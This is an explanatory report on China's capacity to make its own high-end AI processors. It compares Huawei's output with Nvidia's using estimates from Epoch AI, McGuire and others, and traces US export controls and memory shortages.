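# Can China supply its own high-end AI processors, and how much would that change its leverage in a chip supply crisis?

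## What an AI processor is made of, and what a supply crisis would be

An AI processor, or accelerator, is a chip built to train or run artificial intelligence models. The leading designer is the American company Nvidia, and the leader in China is Huawei, a maker of telecoms equipment and phones, with its Ascend series. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most capable processors and the machines that make them, and Japan and the Netherlands have added their own restrictions. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) traces China's wish to do without foreign suppliers to a 2014 policy, which called for a world-leading Chinese industry in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030. China's position varies considerably from one step of that chain to the next.

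### From design file to server

Engineers design a processor with electronic design automation (EDA), software that turns a description of what the chip should do into a layout that a factory can print. One program maps the description onto standard blocks of transistors, another places the blocks and routes the wires between them, and others check timing, power and compliance with the factory's rules. A process node is a generation of manufacturing, and a smaller number means more transistors per square millimetre. At the 3 nm node, the factory's rules number more than 25,000. An error that reaches the manufactured chip at the leading nodes costs $50–100 million and causes a delay of six to twelve months. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) gives these figures and puts the combined world share of Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA at over 85%. The research firm TrendForce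 (2025) puts it at 74% for 2024, perhaps because it defines the market more broadly, and cites a trade-press figure of more than 80% for the three firms' share in China.

Chinese suppliers met only a little over 10% of the country's need for chip-design software in 2024, according to another TrendForce estimate. They have good individual tools, but each program's output feeds the next, so a designer who replaces one must rerun every later step. A complete set of Chinese tools would avoid mixing suppliers in this way. Huawei has now linked tools from several Chinese developers and tested them on a real chip project, according to TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026). The article doesn't name the process node, so the chip may have been much simpler than an AI processor. In the same month, Empyrean, a major Chinese developer, was still buying companies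 to fill gaps in verification, placement and routing, according to Li's *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools* (2026). For now, China imports most of its design software, mostly under licences that end when the customer stops paying, so a lasting ban could take away tools already in use.

Next, a factory called a foundry prints the circuit on a silicon wafer, layer by layer, and cuts the wafer into dies, the single pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. The share of dies that work, called the yield, drops steeply as dies get bigger. In an example from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, a process with a 70% yield on a 137 mm² phone chip would have a 12% yield on an 800 mm² die, about the largest a foundry can print.

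Taiwan's TSMC has roughly 90% of the world's advanced-node production, by Epoch AI's count. China's leading foundry, SMIC, makes 7 nm-class dies with about half as many transistors per square millimetre as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest generation. Chinese designers would rather use TSMC, but McGuire explains in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that US rules prohibit them from having advanced AI processors made abroad. They must therefore use Chinese foundries, which rely on imported machines. The best-known example is lithography, the printing of circuits with light. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced (EUV) lithography machines and cannot sell them to China. The markets for other machines are nearly as concentrated. *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, attributes 90% of the market for rapid thermal processing tools to three firms that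 it counts as American, and 84% of the market for one family of furnaces to two Japanese firms, though those shares may have changed since.

Ordinary memory cannot deliver data to the processor die fast enough, so AI processors use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies placed right beside the processor die and linked to it by thousands of fine connections. The main producers are SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. HBM made up about two-thirds of component costs for the four leading US designers by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). In China, CXMT and the smaller XMC are only starting to make HBM in volume, and Huawei has relied on foreign stacks that it stockpiled or smuggled.

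Packaging joins dies and HBM side by side on an interposer, a slice of silicon with dense copper wiring, to make one finished processor. A processor often holds two or more dies, so counts of dies and processors differ. TSMC does this work for Nvidia. China is much stronger in packaging than in printing or memory, because chip companies have sent their packaging to firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades. The most advanced equipment is still largely foreign. In Epoch AI's inventory of the machines for bonding dies on top of one another, the main suppliers are European, American and Japanese, though most of the bonding machines fall outside export controls and China can buy them.

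The last step is assembling the processors into servers. Nvidia's standard rack connects 72 processors. Huawei compensates for its weaker processors by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 across 16 racks, and it plans a system of 8,192. Epoch AI considers this arguably the area where Huawei competes best with Nvidia. China also has big server makers in Lenovo and Inspur, so of the five steps this one probably depends least on foreign suppliers. However, Huawei's programming software is far less mature than Nvidia's, and users get less of the hardware's theoretical performance.

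### The scarcest input sets the output

A processor missing one part is not a processor. Suppose a country has dies for one million processors and memory for 300,000. It can finish 300,000. The remaining dies go into storage, and another foundry would only add to the pile. More generally, if a design needs *d* dies and *m* memory stacks, and a country has *D* dies, *M* stacks, packaging capacity for *K* processors and a packaging yield of *y*, then

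output = *y* × the smallest of (*D*/*d*, *M*/*m*, *K*).

Something close to this seems to have happened in 2025. McGuire cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million dies that year but would finish only 200,000–300,000 processors because it lacked HBM. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best processor at the time, uses two dies, so 1.5 million dies would have been enough for about 750,000 processors. The severity of the memory shortage is uncertain, since Epoch AI, counting stockpiled and smuggled stacks, later estimated the year's output at 800,000.

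The scarcest input changes over time. For the large US designers, it was packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, then memory after TSMC expanded its packaging lines. Dies were less scarce throughout, since the four largest designers used only about 12% of the world's advanced dies in 2025 and could outbid phone makers for more. An estimate of Chinese output based only on foundry capacity can therefore be far too high, and one based only on memory could become too low once memory is plentiful.

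Designers can also use slower memory in place of HBM. Huawei built one version of its 2026 processor, the Ascend 950PR, around a kind that CXMT can probably supply in quantity. That version moves data at 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the version with HBM. Huawei aims the 950PR at the part of running a model that needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little data movement. If HBM runs short, manufacturers can still make more processors this way, but the extra ones will be less suited to work that needs a lot of data movement.

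### Three meanings of self-supply

The claim that China makes half of its own AI chips can mean at least three things. The loosest is that Chinese brands win half of domestic sales. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* repeats a TrendForce projection of this kind, which gives domestic suppliers 50% of the Chinese AI chip market in 2026. Those suppliers would get the revenue, but the parts in their chips could still come from abroad.

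A second meaning is that the processors are assembled in China, though their main parts may still come from abroad. When analysts took apart a 910C, they found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

In the strict sense, a processor is China's own only if it is made without any input that a foreign government can withhold, including machines, spare parts and design software as well as components. This is the meaning that matters in a supply crisis, and it gives by far the lowest number. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend processors, all sold under a Chinese brand. About 750,000 of them use the slower memory, which Chinese firms could supply, 240,000 use Chinese HBM, and the other 510,000 depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM. So about two-thirds could have Chinese memory, and 16% have Chinese HBM. If the machines and design software must also be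 Chinese, the count is probably close to zero today.

Stockpiles fit none of these meanings neatly. A Samsung memory stack in a Huawei warehouse is foreign, but no one can now withhold it. A stockpile of these stacks works like domestic supply until it runs out, which Epoch AI expects to happen in 2026. An imported machine is similar, but it needs parts and servicing to keep running.

### The controls, from 2022 to now

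The first US measures targeted individual companies. In 2019 Washington put Huawei on the Entity List, a register of foreign firms that need a US licence to receive certain goods, and in 2020 it extended the restrictions to any factory that used American technology to make chips for Huawei. In October 2022 it began requiring licences to supply anyone in China with advanced AI processors or the tools to make advanced chips. Nvidia released slightly weaker models that fell just under the limits, and a year later the US government changed the limits to cover them. Japan and the Netherlands introduced licensing for chipmaking machines in 2023, after talks with Washington. Their rules are looser in some respects. For example, the Dutch company ASML may still sell China its older DUV lithography machines.

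The United States restricted HBM next. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* lists a country-wide restriction on it first among eight measures announced on 2 December 2024. Buyers had time to prepare, and Epoch AI estimates that Samsung alone shipped 7 million stacks to Chinese customers that month.

Since then the US has both tightened and loosened its controls. A ban on design software in May 2025 lasted little more than a month, The Wire China reported. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the licensing system, stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar processors. It now decides case by case, and the US government takes a 25% fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The H200 is a generation old, and Nvidia's newer flagship Blackwell processors remain off limits.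 China also requires approval for imported processors, and in November 2026 an estimated 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting clearance from Beijing.

The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and concerns processors that never enter China. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia hardware in data centres in Southeast Asia. An exporter now needs a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide companies headquartered in China with computing above a set threshold (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The threshold is roughly the rated computing power of 760 Nvidia H100s, a 2022 processor that analysts often use as a unit of computing power. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts companies headquartered in the United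 States. It scraps the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the Trump administration never applied.

China can still buy design software, materials, machines for making ordinary chips and, under licence, some advanced processors. CXMT, its best hope for making high-bandwidth memory (HBM), is not on the Entity List and can buy American equipment. China would therefore still have a lot to lose from a full cut-off.

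### Leverage, and three kinds of crisis

Leverage is the power to get concessions by threatening a loss. How much leverage a country has depends on what the other side would lose after turning to its alternatives, and on what the country itself would lose by carrying out the threat. Suppose China wants 100 processors a year and imports 60 of them. If Chinese factories could make another 40 in time, stopping the imports would leave China 20 short, while the sellers would lose their revenue on all 60. Self-supply therefore weakens threats against China, but it gives China no new way to hurt anyone else.

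A cut-off stops new processors from arriving, but installed ones keep running, so the damage starts small and grows as models require more computing power and old hardware wears out.

In one kind of crisis, the United States and its allies would cut China off, extending restrictions that already exist. FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026) summarises an April 2026 bill that would tighten the limits on high-end chipmaking machines and bring Dutch and Japanese rules into line with them. The harshest cut-off would also affect machines already in China. ASML needs a Dutch licence to service its more advanced DUV machines there and to supply spare parts and software updates, and the Dutch government could refuse it.

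In another kind of crisis, a war or blockade stops Taiwan's plants for everyone. Nvidia would lose its source of dies and probably much of its packaging. South Korea could still make HBM, but by the scarcest-input rule, memory without dies yields no processors. Half-finished goods would not help for long, since TSMC makes a die only about 16 weeks before the finished processor ships. China would lose its H200 imports, but SMIC's lines would not stop just because TSMC's had. SMIC, though far behind in normal times, could then account for a large share of the world's remaining production.

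China can also restrict supplies to other countries. It is a major source of rare earth magnets, gallium and germanium, and it has about half of world capacity for the ordinary chips that go into cars and appliances, according to CSIS. When Beijing tightened its licensing of such materials in October 2025, exports of some of them to the United States, Japan, South Korea and Europe slowed sharply or all but stopped. China's ability to make its own AI processors matters indirectly here, because the less it needs from abroad, the longer it can withstand retaliation and keep restricting exports.

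## The case that China will remain far short

The processors Huawei makes each year have only a few percent of the total computing power of those Nvidia makes. Epoch AI argued in 2026 that the gap will stay wide until at least 2030. McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, reached much the same conclusion in December 2025 while arguing against the Trump administration's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 to China. Both estimate how many processors each company makes in a year, multiply the number of each type by its rated computing power, and compare the totals.

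### The estimate for 2026, step by step

The common unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Computing power here means the number of arithmetic operations a processor could do each second if it never had to wait for data. A processor can do more operations a second when it uses fewer bits for each number, since shorter numbers take less work. Epoch AI divides a processor's speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second. Huawei's Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as 0.5 H100-equivalents. The older 910C has no built-in support for the 8-bit format, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds instead, which gives about 0.8.

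The 950DT is the version of the 950 with HBM, and it has the same dies as the 950PR. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 works out like this:

| Processor | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents each | H100-equivalents in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.5 | 375,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.5 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.5 | 40,000 |
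| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 0.8 | 344,000 |
| All | | 1,500,000 | | about 880,000 |

Nvidia's 5.9 million processors have the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei's total is 3.8% of that, because Nvidia makes about four times as many processors and its average processor is between six and seven times as powerful as Huawei's.

Chinese factories could supply the memory for only 990,000 of the processors, equivalent to 495,000 H100s, or about 2.2% of Nvidia's output. Only 240,000 have Chinese HBM, equivalent to 120,000 H100s, or 0.5% of Nvidia's output.

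The total of 1.5 million units seems about right. Epoch AI notes that it matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's own expectations. More recently, the market research firm IDC found that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from a little over 300,000 a year earlier (TechNode, *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%*, 2026). To reach 1.5 million, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half, 60% more than in the first. That is plausible for a company growing this fast, but 1.5 million seems more likely to be somewhat high than far too low.

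The split between memory sources is much less certain. Epoch AI inferred the amount of smuggled HBM from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue, and describes the result as highly speculative. The figure for Chinese HBM depends heavily on timing. Epoch AI assumed that CXMT would reach its forecast capacity for 2026 only at the end of the year, and that a finished processor ships five months after work on its memory begins. Without these two assumptions, the estimate of how many processors Huawei could make with Chinese HBM in 2026 would rise from 240,000 to 960,000. Huawei's total would then be about 1.24 million H100-equivalents, still only 5.4% of Nvidia's. The top of Epoch AI's own range for that share is 6%.

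### Why one Huawei processor counts for so little

Nvidia's counterpart to the 950 in 2026 is the B300. The B300 is rated at 13.5 quadrillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, which both processors can use to run models. That is 6.75 times the 950's 2 quadrillion. Even the H100, which went on sale in 2022, is about twice as fast as the 950 on 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's dies have denser transistors, and they are also larger and use more power.

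The 950 also has weaker specifications than its predecessor, the 910C. Huawei cut the size of each of the processor's two dies from about 665 mm² to about 400 mm². Epoch AI thinks the likely reason is yield, since the 950 relies much less on TSMC's dies and more on SMIC's. McGuire goes further, suggesting that TSMC may have made nearly all the dies for the older Ascends and SMIC few or none.

McGuire and Epoch AI both expect the performance gap per processor between Nvidia and Huawei to grow. McGuire put it at about five times in late 2025 and expects seventeen times by the second half of 2027. Epoch AI's figure for 2027 is 17.5. Nvidia will have released two new generations by then. Huawei's next processor, the Ascend 960, should be about twice as fast as the 950, which would make it roughly equal to Nvidia's H100.

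Huawei has since brought its plans forward and now intends to launch the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). McGuire had not expected Huawei to beat the H200 until the fourth quarter of 2027, so it could do so nine months sooner than he thought. However, an earlier launch would not increase the supply of memory, and Huawei admitted at the event where it announced the new dates that it could not make enough processors to meet demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026).

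### McGuire's two scenarios

When McGuire wrote, public estimates of Huawei's output varied so much that he worked out two cases. For the median case, he took the top of the published range for 2025 and assumed steady growth. For the high case, he doubled those figures.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output, median | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei's output, high | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
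| Nvidia's output | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, median | under 3% | about 2% | 1% |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high | 5% | 4% | 2% |

Huawei's share falls in both cases even though its output grows fivefold. In 2025 it makes only 910Cs, in 2026 half of its processors are the weaker 950s, and in 2027 all of them are. McGuire assumes that Nvidia, by contrast, shifts to more powerful processors, with each new generation making up 20% of its production in the first year and 80% in the second. He calculates that if Huawei made a hundred times as many processors in 2027 as in 2025, it would still have less than half of Nvidia's computing power.

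At Epoch AI's conversion rates, McGuire's scenarios for 2026 come to 650,000 and 1.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's own figure is 880,000. For 2025, the high scenario was the better guess. McGuire described its figure of 800,000 processors as twice the highest public estimate, but Epoch AI later settled on the same number.

McGuire's figures for Nvidia may be too high. The high scenario for Huawei in 2027 is about 2 million H100-equivalents. If that is 2% of Nvidia's output, Nvidia would have to make about 100 million that year, a level Epoch AI doesn't expect it to reach until 2028. Epoch AI also puts Nvidia's 2026 output at 5.9 million processors, compared with McGuire's 6.75 million. Huawei's 2027 output could therefore be somewhat more than 2% of Nvidia's, though still a very small share.

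Huawei may be able to match the performance of an Nvidia rack, but only by using more than five times as many processors, which limits how many systems it can build. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) quotes a news report that White House officials had found Huawei's 384-processor CloudMatrix system to perform as well as Nvidia's 72-processor rack. This is plausible on paper, since 384 of Huawei's 910C processors add up to about 300 H100-equivalents. But McGuire estimates that even in the high scenario, Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 of these systems by 2027, while Nvidia builds almost 300,000 racks.

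### Why estimates for 2025 run from 200,000 to 800,000

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (Bloomberg Law, 2025). According to McGuire, people familiar with Huawei's plans put the figure at 300,000–400,000. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) put the year's shipments at 805,000. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000.

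A large part of the difference probably comes from foreign parts. Patel and colleagues count every Ascend that Huawei shipped, wherever its parts came from. They estimate that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of US export controls, and that Chinese companies had bought 13 million foreign HBM stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes Kessler as saying that "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000". If he meant what Huawei could make without stockpiled foreign parts, his figure and the 805,000 could both be roughly right. As a count of finished processors, 200,000 was clearly too low, because Huawei shipped more than that in the first half of the year alone, according to IDC.

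Confusion between dies and processors adds to the spread. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to use up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, compared with up to 1 million in 2025. The 2026 plan was for about 600,000 910Cs, according to The Japan Times, which carried the story, and 100,000 of a new processor with four dies, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. Since each 910C has two dies, the 1.6 million dies would make only about 700,000 processors. The die counts also included dies that Huawei already had in inventory, according to IEEE ComSoc's version of the story, so they overstate new production.

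The SemiAnalysis estimate that McGuire cites, of only 200,000–300,000 finished processors in 2025, may be a mistake. Patel and colleagues give a similar number, 250,000–300,000, but for 2026 and only for the processors that CXMT's memory could support. They considered the Commerce Department's estimate of 200,000 for 2025 "significantly off the mark". McGuire also cites SemiAnalysis for 1.5 million dies in 2025, whereas Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies for about 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million of the older 910B. If they are right, Huawei was short of memory in 2025 but still finished more than half of the processors it had dies for.

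They also disagree with McGuire about SMIC. He suspects that SMIC made few or none of the older Ascend processors, but by September 2025 they thought it had the capacity to make far more processors than Huawei could find memory for.

### Two lower forecasts for 2026

The researcher Erich Grunewald expected much less from Huawei in 2026 than Epoch AI does. He forecast that China would acquire computing power equivalent to 320,000 B300s that year, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. About 60% would come from legally imported H200s and about 25% from Ascends made in China. The rest would come from smuggled processors and Ascends made illegally abroad for Huawei.

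ChinaTalk's spring 2026 count, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, treats the B200, a close relative of the B300, as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. At that rate, Grunewald's total is 800,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 375,000 to 1.5 million. A rate based on 4-bit speeds would make these figures about a third higher. The total is close to Epoch AI's 880,000 only by coincidence, because Grunewald counted everything China acquires and Epoch AI counts only what Huawei makes. His figure for Ascends made in China is about 200,000, less than a quarter of Epoch AI's. His largest item, the H200s, depended on approvals that Beijing was still holding up in November.

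The disagreement about Huawei is over memory. Providing 200,000 H100-equivalents would take about 250,000 910Cs. That is close to the number Patel and colleagues thought CXMT's memory would allow in 2026, and to the 240,000 processors with Chinese HBM in Epoch AI's estimate. The three estimates therefore roughly agree on how many processors Huawei can make with Chinese HBM, but Epoch AI also counts processors with foreign HBM and those with slower memory.

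Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading language models and for running models at scale. They also expected the foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025. Huawei then designed a processor around slower memory, and in the first half of 2026 it shipped about twice as many processors as either forecast allowed for the whole year. Forecasts that treat HBM as a hard limit have therefore been too low on processor numbers. They may have been less wrong about useful computing power, which depends on how well the 950PR works in practice.

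### The projections for 2028 and 2030

For later years, Epoch AI's main projection includes only processors with Chinese HBM. On that basis, Huawei's output would grow about eightfold, from about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 to about 1 million in 2028. The 880,000 figure for 2026 is not comparable because it includes processors with foreign or slower memory. Nvidia's output would reach nearly 100 million in 2028, so Huawei would produce about 1% as much.

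Epoch AI splits the gap in total computing power between Nvidia and Huawei into two factors, the amount of usable HBM each company has and the computing power it gets from each gigabyte. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a total gap of nearly 200 times. By 2028 its advantage in HBM falls to 11 times, because China's memory makers are expanding quickly. But its advantage per gigabyte grows to 9 times, so the total gap is still about 100 times. If this is right, plentiful memory would help Huawei a great deal, but it would still need better processors to come close to Nvidia.

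The projection is uncertain in both directions. It assumes that Huawei will have enough dies and packaging for its HBM, so output will be lower if either runs short. It also leaves out processors with slower memory, which are half of Huawei's units in 2026. Epoch AI sees no sign in Huawei's published plans that the company will keep making them, but it could do so if the shortage is bad enough. Nvidia's output depends heavily on how much memory goes into the Rubin Ultra, which Epoch AI expects to make up most of the company's production in 2028. Reports range from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte per processor, and the more each one needs, the fewer Nvidia can make. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, the gap in 2028 is more than 20 to 1.

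Even smuggling on a very large scale would not close the gap with Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese suppliers, Epoch AI estimates that its output would reach about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. Smuggling that much would cost more than $40 billion, which Epoch AI considers implausible.

Epoch AI offers only a rough calculation for 2030. It assumes that China's memory makers will be processing 2 million wafers a month by the end of that year, more than the 1.4 million in some other estimates, and that 30% will go to HBM. It also guesses at the processor's specifications, since Huawei hasn't published any for the Ascend 980. The result is 12–18 million H100-equivalents, or 12–18% of Nvidia's projected output in 2028. China could therefore remain far behind Nvidia while producing 14 to 20 times what Huawei makes in 2026, and more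 than half of what Nvidia makes in 2026.

### What the comparison leaves out

H100-equivalents measure how quickly a processor does arithmetic, not how quickly it can get data from its memory. Memory speed matters a lot for running models because the processor has to reread much of the model from memory to produce each piece of text. For example, China bought roughly 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. ChinaTalk counts them as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but considers an H20 arguably better than an H100 for running models.

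Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth than on computing power. Its 950DT has about the same bandwidth as an H100, although it counts as only half an H100 by computing power. Measured by bandwidth, Huawei's output with Chinese HBM is still only 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028, about three times its share by computing power. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, the two chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar, though the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. The 950PR, however, has only 40% of the 950DT's bandwidth but counts for just as many H100-equivalents, so counting in H100-equivalents overstates its value for work that needs a lot of memory bandwidth.

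Software makes Huawei's position worse. On paper, a 910C has about 80% of the computing power of an H100, but researchers at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, found that it performed only 60% as well as an H100, according to McGuire. If all Ascends fell short by that much, Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents would amount to about 660,000. Training new models seems to be especially difficult. When DeepSeek tried to train one on Ascends, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete the run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

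Including Chinese companies other than Huawei would raise the country's total output of AI processors by perhaps 30% over Huawei's alone, measured in H100-equivalents. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese companies had produced about 904,000 H100-equivalents by spring 2026, with a 90% range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei accounted for about 700,000 of these and nine other companies for the rest, led by Alibaba's chip unit T-Head. In the first half of 2026, according to TechNode, T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon together had 19% of the units shipped in China, compared with Huawei's 28%. But the other companies' processors are mostly weak. T-Head's 470,000 units, for example, come to only 70,500 H100-equivalents.

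The United States also has suppliers other than Nvidia. McGuire estimates that Google's processors added computing power equal to about 34% of Nvidia's in 2025, so including the other companies in both countries leaves the ratio roughly unchanged. The think tank IFP got a similar result when it compared the two countries as a whole. It estimates that with no exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026.

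China gets a lot of computing power from abroad, so low domestic output has not left Chinese companies with only a few percent of what their American rivals have. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in spring 2026, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, and that Chinese processors provided less than a third. About 460,000 H100-equivalents were legal imports, and a similar amount was smuggled. Another million or so was in data centres abroad, where Chinese companies rented it. The smuggled amount may be larger, since Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, say that restricted Nvidia processors drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China.

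A comparison with Nvidia also does not show how much China needs, because Nvidia sells to most of the world. McGuire argues that China's demand is growing much faster than its production. He points out that American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, mainly, he says, because the Chinese companies cannot get enough processors. Lower revenues could also explain some of the difference, but there are more direct signs of a shortage. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans after the US restricted overseas rentals in November 2026. Both companies and ByteDance are now moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). This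 will add to the orders that Huawei already cannot fill. Nvidia still shipped 678,000 processors in China in the first half of 2026, about a third of the total, and Huawei would have had to more than double its shipments to replace them one for one.

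## The case that China already has enough, or soon will

China needs enough processors to train its own models and run them for its own users, and it may be able to do that with chips weaker than Nvidia's. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, told reporters in September 2026 that Chinese chips might be less advanced, but "at least their supply is assured", according to Media OutReach Newswire's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026), a summary that Huawei issued. He expects China to become self-sufficient across the whole semiconductor supply chain sooner or later.

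Chinese state media go further. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) quotes the industry expert Xiang Ligang, who calls the momentum of Chinese chip technology "unstoppable", but also the economist Liu Gang, who warns that clever designs are not enough if manufacturing capacity can't keep up. Some Western analysts partly agree that China is catching up, including Charlie Chan of the bank Morgan Stanley, who wrote that the "effective gap is narrowing" as Chinese companies improve packaging, networking and software, according to The Straits Times in *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2026 that his company's share of the Chinese market was zero.

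Xu expects supply and demand for AI hardware to balance worldwide in about 2029, and perhaps a little later in China, according to *华为开创AI时代计算架构* (母, 2026), a fuller Chinese account of the same session. He does not claim that China has enough already.

### How much would be enough

Huawei's own figures give a rough idea of the need. Liao Heng, chief scientist of its chip-design arm HiSilicon, expects that within two years six or seven Chinese companies will be training models with 10–40 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). He thinks this calls for clusters of roughly 200,000 to 256,000 processors. If each company built one, they would need 1.2–1.8 million processors in total, or 600,000–900,000 H100-equivalents at the Ascend 950DT's rating of half an H100.

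Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese HBM. If both figures are right, Huawei could equip all of these companies with less than one year's output. This is probably the best numerical support for the view that China will soon have enough.

Running the models also takes processors, and that need is growing much faster. Chinese AI services now process about 500 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. David Wang, another of Huawei's rotating chairmen, expects this to reach the order of a million trillion by 2030, according to 杨 (2026), in *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲*. That would be a 2,000-fold increase. Epoch AI's optimistic calculation has Huawei's annual output growing only 14 to 20 times from 2026 to 2030. Better software and smaller models would let each processor handle more tokens, and Huawei sells processors, so Wang has a reason to predict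 high demand. Even so, a supply that is enough in 2028 might fall well short by 2030.

### A larger share of a restricted market

Chinese designers have taken a lot of the domestic market from Nvidia, but estimates of how much vary widely. In June 2026, TrendForce forecast that Chinese chip suppliers would have 56% of the country's AI server market that year, and that processors Chinese internet companies design for themselves would have another 23% (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*). By August, its forecast for Chinese processors was 90%, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. IDC's counts of units shipped give Chinese companies a much smaller share. The 2025 count below comes from 腾讯科技's *华为“韬定律”新进展*.

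| Estimate | Period | Chinese designers | Foreign designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | 2025 | 41% | Nvidia 55% |
| TrendForce, June 2026 | 2025 | 66% | 34% |
| Bernstein | 2025 | not given | Nvidia 40% |
| IDC | First half of 2026 | at least 47% | Nvidia 34% |
| TrendForce, June 2026 | 2026, forecast | 79% | 21% |
| Bernstein | 2026, forecast | not given | Nvidia 8% |

On IDC's count, Chinese companies cannot reach a 90% share in 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 processors in the first half of the year. Even if it ships none in the second half, Chinese companies would have to ship about 6.1 million over the year to reach 90%. They shipped 1.65 million in 2025. TrendForce expects their high-end shipments to grow by a little over 83%, and growth at that rate would bring the 2025 total to about 3 million. TrendForce must therefore be counting a narrower market, which may leave out some of the hardware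 that reaches China through unofficial channels. That could also explain Huang's "zero", since Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia officially shipped no new accelerators to Chinese customers in the first half of 2026.

A more basic problem is that market share doesn't account for unmet demand. Suppose Chinese companies want 100 processors a year. In the first year, domestic factories supply 20 and foreign ones 40. In the second, domestic factories supply 30, but export controls cut the foreign supply to 5. The domestic share rises from 33% to 86%, but buyers get 35 processors instead of 60.

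Prices and waiting times suggest that many buyers still cannot get the processors they need. Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, telling customers that components were scarce, according to The Straits Times. A supplier that could meet demand would find it hard to raise the price so much on a processor it had only just started making.

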